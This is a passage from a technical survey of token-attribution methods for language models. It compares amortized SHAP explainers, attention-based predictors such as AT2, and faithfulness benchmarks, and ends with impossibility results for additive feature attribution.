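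On three datasets about news articles, personal incomes and company bankruptcies, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs per input to match FastSHAP's accuracy. The FastSHAP paper tested the method only on images and on tables with a fixed number of columns, not on text. By default, FastSHAP replaces the original model with a copy trained on masked inputs, which approximates the conditional value function. That function gave half the credit to "Kong", a word the model ignored. FastSHAP also works with other value functions.

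Yang and colleagues trained an explainer for text classifiers. Unlike FastSHAP, it learns from Shapley values that they estimated with many model runs. The explainer was up to 60 times faster than the usual estimation. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment*, about 5,000 training texts are enough for high accuracy, but each model needs its own training set.

The trained explainer returns the same scores every time for the same input, so its rankings don't change with the random seed. But it also repeats its mistakes exactly, so users can't spot them by comparing runs.

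Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues adapted FastSHAP to models that answer questions about images, where the number of tokens varies. Their explainer, Seq2SHAP, takes the hidden states from a middle layer of the model as input. They train it on stored KernelSHAP estimates because running such a large model on new coalitions at every training step would take too much compute. The table gives the compute used per question and the correlation with KernelSHAP at 1,500 samples, on a dataset not used to train Seq2SHAP.

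| Method | Model runs | Seconds | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 1,500 samples | 1,500 | 23.37 | 1 (reference) |
| KernelSHAP, 850 samples | 850 | 13.42 | 0.9988 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 200 | 3.30 | 0.9940 |
| Seq2SHAP | 2 | 0.13 | 0.9887 |

The speed-up is 187-fold, but the correlation compares summaries of how far each answer relied on the text instead of the image, not token scores. Each summary averages the scores of all text tokens and of all image regions, so errors in single tokens can cancel out. The row for 200 samples suggests that they do, since Yang and colleagues found that two 200-sample runs on restaurant reviews ranked the tokens very differently. Seq2SHAP is therefore a good replacement for KernelSHAP for computing the summary, but a less certain one for ranking words.

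### Learning a coefficient for each attention head

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, AT2 (Attribution with Attention), learns to predict the effect of removing tokens from the attention weights. It deals with one of the problems with raw attention, that nobody knows how much each head matters to the output. Training works as follows:

1. Collect 2,000 prompts and let the model answer them.
2. For each prompt, block attention to a random half of the tokens, on average, and record the log odds of the original answer. Repeat this 32 times.
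3. Predict each of these results by adding up the scores of the tokens that remain, where a token's score is a weighted sum of the attention it receives in each head.
4. Adjust the weights in that sum, one coefficient per head, until the predictions correlate as well as possible with the recorded results.

For a new text, no ablation is necessary. The score of a token or sentence s is

τ(s) = Σ θₗₕ · aₗₕ(s)

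where the sum runs over all heads, θₗₕ is the learned coefficient of head h in layer l, and aₗₕ(s) is the attention that s receives from that head, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Llama-3.1-8B needs only 1,024 coefficients.

In the earlier example, three heads gave "film" weights of 0.9, 0 and 0, and "not" weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5. If the ablations show that the first head has little effect on the output, AT2 might learn coefficients of 0.1, 1 and 1. "Film" then scores 0.09 and "not" scores 1.01. The learned coefficients remove the need to choose between the average and the maximum over heads.

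Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on two tasks. The first was to find which parts of a supplied text influenced the answers of Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, on news summaries and three question-answering datasets. The second was to find which parts of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B writes before its answer influenced that answer, on reading problems and questions about global opinions. They used 400 examples from each dataset and explained each sentence of an answer separately.

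They measured quality in two ways. The top-k drop is

log p(Y | X) − log p(Y | X without its k highest-scoring parts)

where X is the input and Y the answer. They set k to 5. A larger drop means that the method found parts that mattered more.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores together. It removes random sets of tokens, predicts each result by adding up the scores of the tokens that remain, and takes the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual probabilities of the answer. For the toy classifier, the LDS over all eight coalitions is:

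| Scores | LDS |
|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.95 |
| Weight × value | 0.93 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.87 |
| Attention weights | −0.21 |

The main baseline was a separate linear model for each text, fitted to 32, 64, 128 or 256 ablations of that text. AT2 performed about as well as the linear models fitted to many ablations, and consistently better than the average attention weight or the size of the gradient. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did very poorly. In one example about the shortest field goal in a football game, the attention head with the largest coefficient attended to the distances "27", "21" and "25".

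There are two reasons to be cautious about the comparison. Many of the texts contained more tokens than the 256 ablations could reliably separate, so the competing method gave only rough estimates for single tokens. The test also resembled AT2's training, since both measure the effect of ablation. This is appropriate for a method meant to predict that effect, but it disadvantages gradients, which measure something else.

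AT2 was more than twice as fast as one forward pass of Llama-3.1-8B and eight times as fast as a backward pass, even when it had to recompute the attention weights. Training takes the most compute, at 2,000 × 32 = 64,000 forward passes. Fitting a separate model with 32 ablations takes 32 passes per text, so AT2 uses less compute overall after about 2,000 texts. With 256 ablations per text, that threshold falls to 250 texts. Direct ablation is therefore better suited to a developer investigating a dozen failures, and AT2 to a service that attaches citations to every answer.

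Scoring with so little computation also makes new uses practical. Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored the passages supplied with each question in HotpotQA, where most passages are irrelevant, and had the model answer again from the highest-scoring ones. This improved the answers more than selecting passages with 32 ablations per question did.

AT2 still can't use information that attention weights don't contain, such as the tokens' values. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also note that adding up scores ignores interactions between tokens, and that the attention at a given step is the same whichever next token the model samples. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model probably attends to evidence for both, so the scores for "cat" may partly reflect words that supported "dog".

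AT2's scores also have no natural unit. Because training rewards only correlation, doubling every coefficient would fit equally well. The scores can rank the parts of a text, but unlike SHAP scores, they don't add up to a change in the output.

### Learning from human highlights

Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, also trains a small network on attention weights, but this network, ExpNet, learns to predict which words people would mark as the reasons for a label. For each token, it receives 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer, one in each direction between that token and the classification token for each of the 12 heads.

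Mihaila trained ExpNet on two of three tasks at a time (hate speech, film reviews and grammar) and tested it on the third. People had already highlighted the reasons in the hate-speech dataset. For the other two tasks, a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, highlighted most of the training texts, and people highlighted the test texts. The table shows ExpNet's agreement with the human highlights as an F1 score, alongside the scores for the best of 12 other methods, SHAP, and random highlighting.

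| Method | Film reviews | Grammar | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| Best other method | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| SHAP | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.276 |
| Random tokens | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |

ExpNet's highlights matched people's most closely on all three tasks. On the grammar task, random highlighting came second, ahead of the other 12 methods. This suggests that the human highlights covered much of each sentence and that the scores on this task are a poor measure of those methods.

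The scores measure plausibility, which Mihaila defends as the better standard where people need to understand an explanation. But a network trained this way could hide the errors a developer is looking for. If BERT relied on a planted token such as "#1", people wouldn't mark it, so ExpNet wouldn't learn to highlight it. Mihaila also trained and tested ExpNet only on texts that BERT had classified correctly, so its explanations of BERT's mistakes are untested. AT2 takes similar input but learns from the effects of removing tokens, so it is better for finding out what a model relied on.

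### Surrogates for closed models

AT2 and ExpNet need attention weights. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* presents ESCI, a method for interfaces that return only text. ESCI trains one network on a model's prompts and answers to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences that the first network scores as most compatible with a given sentence of the answer. Once trained, ESCI needs no further calls to the original model.

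Training ESCI takes 20,000 calls. The version of LIME in the comparison uses up to 1,000 calls per prompt, so ESCI uses fewer calls in total after 20 prompts. But the test prompts had about 15 sentences, and removing each sentence once would take only about 16 calls, including one for the full prompt. ESCI would use fewer calls than that method only after about 1,250 prompts.

To test the selections, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B write short biographies from lists of facts. They generated new biographies from the selected facts alone and from the remaining facts alone, then measured how much better the first group preserved the original sentence. The table shows this difference under three measures, with higher values being better.

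| Selection method | Logical entailment | Sentence similarity | Probability of the original sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching similar wording | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

ESCI came close to LIME on entailment, the paper's preferred measure, but was far behind on the other two. Matching the wording worked much better on those two, probably because biographies repeat many of the facts almost word for word.

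ESCI also learns mainly from which prompts and answers occur together. A prompt sentence can fit an answer well without having influenced it, for example when the model had already learned the fact in training. The paper therefore describes its method as observational, not causal.

### When the text is unfamiliar

Ablation measures how the model responds to the text being explained. A learned shortcut predicts this response after training on other texts, so its accuracy depends on how similar those texts are to this one.

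The best evidence that such predictions carry over comes from AT2. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained one set of coefficients on examples from each test dataset and another on a general collection of instructions or reasoning problems, and the two sets performed similarly. Coefficients learned with single tokens also worked for whole sentences. But the general collections resembled the tests, since both consisted mostly of questions, summaries and reasoning problems. The experiments don't show whether the same heads matter for computer code or for a long exchange with software tools.

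The other tests were narrower. Seq2SHAP's new dataset contained yes/no questions about everyday photographs, and so did part of its training data. ExpNet was transferred between three English classification tasks, always with BERT. The ESCI paper says that its surrogates remain task-specific.

Rare behaviour is harder for AT2 to handle than a new subject. Suppose a model changes its answer whenever a prompt contains an unusual string, and one attention head detects that string. If the string never occurs in the 2,000 training prompts, nothing in training would lead AT2 to give that head a large coefficient. The string could then score close to zero in the one text where it determined the answer, whereas removing it would reveal its effect immediately.

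Developers can check a learned shortcut with a moderate amount of compute. For AT2, they could ablate each of 100 new texts 32 times and calculate the LDS. This needs 3,200 forward passes, 5% of what training took. For an explainer like FastSHAP, they could look for a warning sign by measuring how far the predicted scores are from the required sum before the correction. This takes only two model runs per text, but a small gap doesn't guarantee accurate scores. Neither check is likely to find a trigger that occurs once in a million texts, so ablating the text itself is safer when a single decision matters.

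## Faithfulness tests that compare SHAP with internal sources

Ablation tests that compare SHAP with internal methods often measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung and colleagues used in their 2020 benchmark ERASER.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let f(x) be the probability a model gives to its predicted class for the text x, and let r_b be the b% of tokens that a method ranks highest. Eggen and colleagues use these formulas:

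Comprehensiveness = 1/(|B| + 1) · Σ [ f(x) − f(x without r_b) ]

Sufficiency = 1/(|B| + 1) · Σ [ f(x) − f(r_b alone) ]

Both sums run over a set B of percentages. High comprehensiveness is good because removing important tokens should lower the probability, and low sufficiency is good because keeping only those tokens should nearly preserve it.

The three-token classifier gives "not good film" a 0.88 probability of being unfavourable. The table shows both measures when only a ranking's top token is removed or kept.

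| Ranking | Top token | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | not | 0.88 − 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.88 − 1.00 = −0.12 |
| Attention weights | film | 0.88 − 0.98 = −0.10 | 0.88 − 0.50 = 0.38 |

SHAP does better on both. Its sufficiency is negative because the classifier is even more certain about "not" alone than about the full text.

The two measures can also conflict. If "awful" and "dreadful" are each enough to decide the label, a method that ranks "awful" first gets an ideal sufficiency of 0, but its comprehensiveness is also 0 because "dreadful" still decides the label after "awful" is removed.

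### SHAP and attention on BERT classifiers

Eggen and colleagues tested BERT models fine-tuned on short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDb) and news topics (AG News). They replaced removed tokens with the mask symbol and set B to 0%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Removing 0% causes no drop in probability, and the formula divides the sum of the other three drops by 5. A comprehensiveness of 0.227 therefore means that the probability dropped by about 0.38 on average over those three steps.

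Their most successful internal method uses the attention that the classification token gives to each token t, since BERT makes its prediction from that position. The method multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the predicted class's logit, with negative gradients set to zero, and averages over all heads and layers:

score(t) = mean of [ A_CLS,t · max(0, ∂logit/∂A_CLS,t) ]

Here A_CLS,t is the attention weight from the classification token to t. Eggen and colleagues present these scores as Shapley values, but the payoff is only a sum of fixed numbers, as with the repaired attention flow. The method needs one forward and one backward pass.

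| Method | SST-2, compr. | SST-2, suff. | IMDb, compr. | IMDb, suff. | AG News, compr. | AG News, suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.070 | 0.279 | 0.039 | 0.302 | 0.020 | 0.296 |
| Attention from the classification token | 0.134 | 0.221 | 0.133 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.208 |
| The same attention with gradients | 0.227 | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.208 | 0.144 | 0.170 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.149 | 0.178 | 0.179 | 0.163 | 0.160 |

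Raw attention did better than random scores on every dataset, and adding gradients improved it further. On short reviews, SHAP and attention with gradients were too close to separate. On news topics, SHAP was better on both measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. On long reviews, attention with gradients had much higher comprehensiveness, while SHAP had better sufficiency.

The gradients were only part of the reason for the improvement. An earlier method, Grad-SAM, uses the same products of weights and gradients but sums them over all positions instead of using only the classification token's attention. Its comprehensiveness on long reviews was 0.115, below that of raw attention from the classification token.

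Sampling error can't explain the close result on short reviews. For sentences of up to 15 tokens, Eggen and colleagues also computed exact Shapley values. These scored 0.215 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.216 for SHAP and 0.209 for attention with gradients.

Too few samples could explain SHAP's weaker comprehensiveness on long reviews, because long texts need more samples. The paper doesn't state how many model runs SHAP used on these reviews. It mentions samples of 100 coalitions only for some of its attention-based methods.

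SHAP may also have scored lower on comprehensiveness because Eggen and colleagues ranked tokens by absolute score. In the toy classifier, this puts "not" and "good" at the top, and removing both lowers the probability of the unfavourable class by 0.38. Ranking tokens by their support for that class would put "not" and "film" at the top, and removing those would lower the probability by 0.76. Attention with gradients discards negative gradients, so it is less likely to rank opposing words highly. Long reviews contain more words that count against the prediction, so ranking by absolute score could reduce SHAP's comprehensiveness more on those reviews.

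### Circular tests

Tests that mask tokens favour methods that compute their scores by masking tokens. To score a 15-token sentence, the exact Shapley calculation runs BERT on all 32,768 masked versions of it. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests use the same mask symbol, so every text they can produce is among those versions. Gradients and attention weights are computed from the unmasked text alone.

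In the toy classifier, the choice of test can decide which method does better, because each method does best when the test removes tokens in the way its own scores assume. Leave-one-out ranks "film" above "good", and weight times value reverses the order. If the test removes a token and rescales the remaining attention, "film" has the larger effect (2 against 1), so leave-one-out does better. If the test replaces the token with a placeholder whose value is 0, "good" has the larger effect (0.4 against 0), so weight times value does better.

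As with the tests of AT2, a circular test suits a method meant to predict the effect of masking, and it can reveal whether a sample was too small. But it favours SHAP in a comparison with attention, so the results for attention with gradients on film reviews are more impressive than they look.

Firmawan and Darnoto, in *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*, report a much clearer advantage for SHAP. They compared it with last-layer attention from the classification token on BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, using film reviews and posts labelled for hate speech. They masked the one, three or five tokens that each method ranked highest and measured the change in the model's confidence. Masking the tokens ranked highest by SHAP caused a larger change in all 24 comparisons. For BERT on film reviews, masking five tokens changed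 confidence by 42.7 percentage points with SHAP and 28.4 with attention.

This is weak evidence against internal methods in general. The attention scores used neither gradients nor earlier layers, and the comparison had no random baseline. The measure takes the absolute change in confidence, so masking a word that opposed the prediction counts as a success even though confidence rises. The effects are also surprisingly large for reviews averaging 231 tokens. In Eggen and colleagues' results on the same dataset, masking 10% to 50% of the tokens, chosen using SHAP, lowered the probability by only about 30 points on average. Differences in training and ranking may explain some of this gap, and they make it unsafe to compare scores across studies.

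A better test would get its correct answer from somewhere other than masking, as the subject-verb test of LRP and the planted-token experiment did.

### Soft masking and the number of words kept

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the ranking of the tokens. Soft-masking measures, which Zhao and Shan applied to generative models in 2024, use the scores themselves. If a token has a score of 0.8, the test keeps it with probability 0.8 and otherwise sets its embedding to zero. The scores must therefore lie between 0 and 1.

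Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, give the formulas as

Soft-NS = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ_keep) / Δ₀

Soft-NC = Δ_remove / Δ₀

Soft-NS measures sufficiency and Soft-NC measures comprehensiveness, and higher is better for both. Each Δ is the Hellinger distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after a change to the input. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical. Δ_keep is measured when high-scoring tokens are more likely to be kept, Δ_remove when they are more likely to be removed, and Δ₀ when every embedding is set to zero.

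Soft masking is meant to avoid the unnatural texts that ordinary masking produces, but this version still sets whole tokens to zero in each sampled text, and averaging over many samples doesn't make the individual texts more natural.

Huang and Chan also found that a method with higher scores on average keeps more words, so it can look more faithful just because the model still has most of the text. The table shows the uncorrected results for Llama-3.1-8B on long film reviews. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines attention with values and gradients.

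| Method | Average number of words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

Random scores came second on sufficiency because they kept the most words.

The correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π:

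(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of tokens. Suppose one method gives three tokens scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. The first keeps 1.8 words on average and the second 1.26, although both rank the tokens identically. With π = 0.42, the correction squares the first set of scores and leaves the second unchanged, so the two methods become equal. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

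Huang and Chan tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three classification datasets and two generation datasets. On corrected sufficiency, all eight attribution methods beat random scores on average for both models. Last-layer attention, integrated gradients and gradient times input were within about 0.01 of one another for each model. However, most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods put the most important words in the wrong order or the models need more context.

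Grad-ELLM had the highest average corrected comprehensiveness (Soft-NC) for both models, at 0.919 and 0.520, compared with 0.779 and 0.499 for random scores. Its larger lead, on the first model, depends on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about passages, where it scored 2.4 (Soft-NC can exceed 1). Without BoolQ, the first model's averages would be 0.57 for attention, 0.55 for Grad-ELLM and 0.50 for random scores. On the second model, random scores beat all eight methods on short film reviews.

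The correction makes the comparison fairer, but the test is still circular because it depends on zero embeddings. Huang and Chan also describe a version that holds the attention weights at their original values. In the toy classifier, removing "film" would then change nothing, so the test would favour LRP with fixed attention over leave-one-out. They did not include SHAP in their comparison.

### When methods disagree

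Jain and Wallace treated low agreement with gradients and leave-one-out as evidence against attention. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) questioned this reasoning by comparing more methods with one another, using DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and a recurrent network on five datasets. The table gives the range of the average Kendall's τ across the datasets. "Attention" means attention rollout for DistilBERT and raw attention weights for the recurrent network.

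| Methods compared | DistilBERT | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP and integrated gradients | 0.39–0.55 | 0.65–0.97 |
| DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT | 0.45–0.60 | 0.58–0.87 |
| GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP | 0.04–0.18 | 0.22–0.81 |
| Attention and each of the other methods | 0.05–0.27 | 0.01–0.32 |

On DistilBERT, the two versions of SHAP agreed with each other about as poorly as attention agreed with the other methods. Each version agreed much more with the technique it borrows from. Rejecting attention for its low agreement would therefore mean rejecting a version of SHAP too.

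Neely and colleagues argue that judging a method by its agreement with others assumes a single ideal ranking, whereas several rankings may be faithful to different aspects of the model. The leave-one-out and LRP rankings in the toy classifier are an example. Even when two methods estimate the same quantity, their disagreement shows only that at least one is inaccurate. This applies to GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP if they use the same baseline, since both are meant to approximate Shapley values.

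Rank correlation can also exaggerate disagreement because it includes unimportant tokens. In one film review, nearly all the methods highlighted "technically", but the average correlation between their full rankings was only 0.01.

More recently, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, studied a BERT model that detects dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. The model reads the transcript followed by "Patient has diagnosis" and a mask symbol, then predicts the missing word. SHAP's partition method agreed with integrated gradients on the direction of 11 of the 20 tokens with the strongest average integrated gradients scores (ten in each direction). About 10 would agree by chance. The rank correlation was 0.36.

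Part of this difference may come from the models rather than the methods. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde averaged integrated gradients over five training runs but applied SHAP to only one, with 500 model evaluations per transcript. They accept that the disagreement alone does not show that either explanation is unfaithful.

Their masking tests provide separate evidence against integrated gradients on this model. They masked the tokens that supposedly supported a dementia diagnosis and then restored them. Restoring the top 20% should have raised the predicted probability of dementia but lowered it by 0.035. On an ordinary BERT classifier trained on the same data, the same procedure raised it by 0.081. They did not run these tests for SHAP, so it is unknown how SHAP's faithfulness compares.

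### Agreement with human or AI judgments

Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people judge whether the explanations match human intuition, but these judgments measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B to classify product reviews, hateful posts and fake news. They then used GPT-4.1 to rank up to 20 words in each text by importance to the label, and treated its list as the correct answer. GradientSHAP found the smallest share of these words in every comparison. For negative reviews it found 47% or 48%, compared with 57% to 62% for integrated gradients and 68% or 69% for their own method, DMDINTEL.

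GPT-4.1 had no access to the models' hidden states or gradients, so its list can't show which words the models used. DMDINTEL doesn't use the model's output either. It fits a linear rule to how one layer's hidden state changes from token to token, extracts the main patterns, and ranks tokens by how strongly their changes match those patterns. It can therefore find prominent words without establishing that they affected the prediction.

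Joshi and colleagues also masked each method's top tokens and measured the fall in accuracy, but they left out SHAP. They tested each of the three models on positive reviews, negative reviews and hateful posts, which gave nine cases. DMDINTEL matched more of GPT-4.1's words than integrated gradients did in all nine, but masking its top tokens lowered accuracy more in only five. A closer match to GPT-4.1's list was therefore a poor indicator of which tokens mattered more to the models.

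### Checking SHAP by steering internal features

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tests SHAP by changing a model's internal state instead of its input text. It uses GPT-2 Small and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a large set, here 32,768 features for layer 7. This version of SHAP uses features rather than tokens as the players.

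Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two probes, small classifiers that predict a review's sentiment from the features at its last token. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network. SHAP scored how much each feature contributed to the probe's output. To check the scores, they raised one feature at a time inside GPT-2, which is called steering, and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

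The table shows rank correlations for the 116 features that the linear probe used and that were active in at least 5% of sentences. The importance column compares the sizes of scores and effects, and the direction column also compares their signs. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Probe | Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256* | −0.054 |
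| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

SHAP identified features with large effects with some success, but it did not predict whether they made the text more positive or negative. For the neural network, the three attribution methods agreed with one another much more closely, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods cannot replace testing the effects directly.

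The steering test is less circular than masking tests because SHAP explains the probe, while steering changes GPT-2. But this also makes a weak correlation harder to interpret. SHAP's scores for the linear probe are exact, so the cause could be that GPT-2 uses the features differently from the probe.

Xie and Al-Moubayed's averaging of the scores causes another problem. For the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its mean activation in 2,000 test sentences and in 100 training sentences. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference is largely due to chance. A feature with a weight of +1 and a mean activation of 0.50 in the test sentences and 0.52 in the training sentences would have an average score of −0.02, even though activating it always pushes the probe toward a positive label. The poor results for direction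 are therefore weak evidence about SHAP scores for individual sentences.

Scores for individual sentences predicted the direction of a feature's effect better than averaged scores did, but still poorly. Xie and Al-Moubayed set active features to zero in 100 sentences and compared the effects with both kinds of score. For the linear probe, the directional correlation was 0.14 with the sentence's own scores and −0.31 with the averages. For the neural network, it was 0.09 and −0.44.

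The importance correlations could also partly reflect how active the features usually are. The steering pushed features harder if they were usually more active, and such features may also get larger average scores. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test on ten random sets of 20 features, none of the 150 results remained significant after correction. But SHAP's average importance correlations were similar to before, at 0.26 and 0.19, so the sets may have been too small to give significant results.

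Xie and Al-Moubayed acknowledge that they tested only one model, layer and task, and that they chose the steering strength using a different measure of sentiment. They computed the scores only at the last token. Steering every position instead of only the last lowered the importance correlations, and those for the neural network were no longer significant.

### Planted changes in sentiment

Neely and colleagues suggested testing attribution methods on artificial data with a known correct ranking. Xie and Al-Moubayed later did something similar with two sets of 100 sentence pairs. In one set, they added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. In the other, they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence. They then checked whether SHAP gave higher scores to the features whose activation had changed than to randomly chosen ones.

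They measured this by the AUROC, the probability that a changed feature scores higher than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Edit | GPT-2's logits moved in the expected direction | SHAP | Probe weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment word added | 70% | 0.792 | 0.610 |
| Sentiment word deleted | 77% | 0.520 | 0.503 |

SHAP found the features affected by an added word but performed close to chance for a deleted word, even though GPT-2 responded to the deletion in most pairs. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word changes many features slightly, so no single feature stands out.

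The test shows which features changed, but not how much each contributed to the change in sentiment. To estimate that, Xie and Al-Moubayed removed the features one at a time from the edited sentence. SHAP's scores correlated with the measured effects at 0.54 for added words and 0.25 for deleted words.

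## What additive scores provably fail to show

When SHAP does badly in a test, the cause may be a small sample, a poor baseline or the test itself. But some failures would remain even if every score were exact, because they follow from giving each token a single number and treating the output as the sum of those numbers.

### Reading a model's behaviour from its scores

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study people who use scores to predict how a model would respond to a changed input. They analyse these questions:

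- Local sensitivity: does the output change if a feature changes slightly?
- Recourse: would a higher or a lower value of a feature, such as a loan applicant's income, improve the result?
- Spurious features: does the output depend on something the model should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray?

In work on cancer trials quoted by Bilodeau and colleagues, Liu, Rizzo and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

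The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A complete method's scores sum to f(x) − E[f(X)], the output for the input x minus the average output over the baseline inputs X. Completeness is also called the efficiency axiom. Linear here means that when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, the method gives each feature the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

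Together, the two properties leave no freedom in an additive model. The score of feature j must be

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]

An additive score compares the model's output at the input with its output at the baseline, and does not depend on the function's slope near the input. The proof uses this to give the score any desired value by changing the model's behaviour further from the input while keeping it the same nearby.

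Three single-feature models show the effect. The input is 1 and the baseline is 0. Straight lines connect each model's outputs at 0, 0.5 and 1 and continue past both ends.

| Model | Output at 0 | At 0.5 | At 1 | At 1.1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |

A and B have the same score, but a small increase in the feature raises the output of A and lowers that of B. A and C behave identically near the input but have different scores. Because there is only one feature, SHAP, integrated gradients and every other complete method give these same scores.

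Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result in terms of a test that decides between two behaviours, such as rising and falling, from the scores alone. Sensitivity is how reliably the test detects one behaviour, and specificity is how reliably it recognizes the other. They prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, so no test based on the scores can beat guessing. The proof assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood, and that the class of possible models can combine the local behaviour with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this. Linear models cannot, and most attribution methods describe them correctly.

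Sensitivity and specificity are worst-case figures, measured on the model for which the test performs worst. Real training might rarely produce such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a random a, the sign of the score contradicted the slope in more than a quarter but fewer than half of cases, which makes it better than chance but unreliable.

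The experiments tested recourse and spurious features, using ten networks trained on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME, which use only the model's behaviour near the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The gradient also has a theoretical advantage for local sensitivity, because it always succeeds if the changes to the input are small enough.

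Switching to another complete and linear method is unlikely to help. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that the usual axioms tend to produce similar scores.

### Testing the question directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then running the model on inputs that answer it. For a spurious feature, a developer can try n random values near the current one and report a dependence if the output ever moves too far. If ε is the smallest change that matters, δ is the range of values and L is the steepest slope the model can have, the chance of detecting a real dependence is

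1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and the test never raises a false alarm. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs detect a dependence on one feature about 92% of the time. For ten features together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate about 20,000 runs for a rate above 90%. The number grows exponentially with the number of features, so the approach suits narrow questions.

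Words don't change in small steps, but Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to carry over to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. For example, suppose a developer wants to know whether replacing "good" with "great" would raise the three-token classifier's rating of "not good film". None of the eight coalitions contains "great", so the Shapley value of +1.76 for "good" would be the same whether "great" raised or lowered the rating. The developer can find out by running the classifier once on "not great film".

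Leave-one-out directly tests what happens when "good" is removed. The theorem applies only to inferring the effects of untested changes from a sum of scores, not to removing tokens and measuring the result.

### Irrelevant features with high scores

Another criticism is that Shapley values can conflict with a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if their current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning one that stops being sufficient if it loses any member, and irrelevant otherwise. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva reported that exact Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.

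*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two binary features. The input to explain is in the first row.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

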